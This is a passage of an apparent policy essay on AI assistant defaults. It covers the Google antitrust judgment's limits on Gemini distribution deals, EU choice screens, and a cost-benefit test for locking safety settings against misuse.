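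Both models also assume that each person uses one product. But about half of AI users regularly use a second assistant, and if a company filled its assistant with advertisements, they could take their questions to the other one without changing a setting. Selling a default should therefore do less harm for assistants than for search, unless an assistant's memory or access to the phone makes it hard to replace.

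### What American and European law now requires

The American search case now limits how Google can distribute its AI products. Judge Mehta's *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), issued on 5 December, applies to Gemini as well as to search. He included AI because chatbots can do much of what a search engine does, and he didn't want Google to repeat with Gemini what it had done with search. However, in September 2025 he had declined to ban payments for defaults, require choice screens or make Google sell Chrome.

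The judgment has four main effects on AI defaults in the United States:

- Google can't refuse a phone maker the Play Store, or any other Google app, because it won't install Gemini.
- Google can't pay a phone maker or network operator on condition that it leaves out a competitor's AI product.
- A contract that pays for Gemini's placement or default status must end within a year.
- Payment for one position can't depend on another, so Apple could be paid for making Google the default in Safari while giving a similar role in Siri to a competitor.

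Google had asked for weaker rules on AI. It argued that it had no market power in AI and should be free to require partners to take Gemini if they wanted Google Maps or YouTube. It also proposed contracts lasting several years that partners could leave once a year. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both requests. He thought that partners had always had a choice in theory, but that in practice Google "held all the cards". He also thought that a fixed end date would give competitors a regular chance to bid.

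Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) also predicted that annual renegotiation would help AI companies compete. In Chen and Schwartz's model, though, bidding more often doesn't by itself change who wins. If Google can still earn the most from a default position, it can buy the position again every year. Yearly contracts should matter more in AI than in search, because the leading model can change within months and a new leader won't have to wait long to bid.

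The judgment doesn't cover many AI defaults. It binds Google but not Microsoft, Apple or Meta, which can still preset their own assistants. It applies only to AI products whose main purpose is answering questions on a wide range of topics, so AI features in Gmail or Google Photos generally fall outside it. It also exempts Chromebooks. Google must share some search data with approved competitors, who could include OpenAI, but by May 2026 it hadn't yet been required to share any because the licence terms and privacy safeguards weren't ready, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*. Google and the government were still arguing over how to apply the order in October, when Google accused the government of overreaching, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

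The rules took effect on 3 February 2026 and will last six years unless a court changes them. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling, or at least to stop AI companies from receiving its data, because it says those companies are already succeeding without help. The government wants the court to uphold the ruling but stop Google sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state enforcers argue that without such a ban Google can use its past gains to buy future defaults. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, also calls the remedies too weak. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government. The appeal was still pending at the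 start of December.

The choice-screen requirement in the EU's Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants as well as browsers and search engines. But a company has to show the screen only for services that the European Commission has formally listed. The Commission's first list, in September 2023, included Chrome, Safari and Google Search but no virtual assistant, so phone owners have seen screens for browsers and search engines instead.

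Decarolis and colleagues found that Europe's choice screen for search engines barely reduced Google's share, so a choice screen for AI assistants might not change much on its own. An assistant that can't use the phone's main functions would also be a poor choice, however prominently the screen displayed it. The Commission's order giving rival assistants better access to Android from July 2027 may therefore have to take effect first.

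### Protecting users and protecting other people

A safety default makes most sense when the person who can turn a protection off is also the person it protects. For example, a chatbot could warn users before they share medical details. Having the warning on from the start helps people who would never have looked for it, and those who find it annoying can turn it off at their own risk, so the company doesn't have to know what is best for everyone.

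Someone in a crisis may turn off a protection that they would want at any other time. Locking it for everyone would be heavy-handed, because most people who turn it off aren't in danger. A company could instead delay the change by a day, or turn the protection back on after a week and ask again. People would still have the choice but be less likely to act on a passing impulse.

Defaults are much weaker when they are meant to stop users from harming others, because the people they target are the most likely to change them, as in the earlier example of an app's filter. A locked setting can stop some of those people, but it also stops people with good reasons to change it, such as a security specialist who needs to attack a company's network to test it, or a doctor who needs details of how people overdose.

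Locking a setting does more good than harm, compared with a default that people can remove, if

M × s × h > N × c

Locking a protection so that users can't turn it off is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the total inconvenience to legitimate users who would have turned it off. The harm prevented depends on how many misusers would turn the protection off, what share of them the lock stops, and how much harm each would do. Suppose 40 misusers and 200 legitimate users would turn a protection off, and half of the misusers would find another tool if they couldn't. The lock stops 20 misusers and inconveniences 200 legitimate users, so it is worthwhile only if each misuse does more than ten times as much harm as the lock does to each legitimate user. Help with a biological weapon would easily meet that threshold, but help with a rude poem almost certainly wouldn't.

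A locked default may stop only a small share of misusers if they can download a model and run it on their own computers, where no company can enforce the setting. If legitimate users are less willing to do this, the lock could inconvenience them while stopping few misusers.

A company can inconvenience fewer legitimate users by unlocking the setting for people who prove they have a legitimate need for it. In the same example, suppose it approves 150 of the 200 legitimate users and mistakenly approves five of the 40 misusers. If half of the other 35 find another tool, the lock stops 17.5 misusers on average and inconveniences 50 legitimate users. The lock is then justified if each misuse does only about three times as much harm as locking out a legitimate user, leaving aside the burden of verification. Verification takes time and requires people to hand over personal information. It also favours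 those with an employer who can vouch for them, so an independent researcher might remain locked out while a large company's staff got access.
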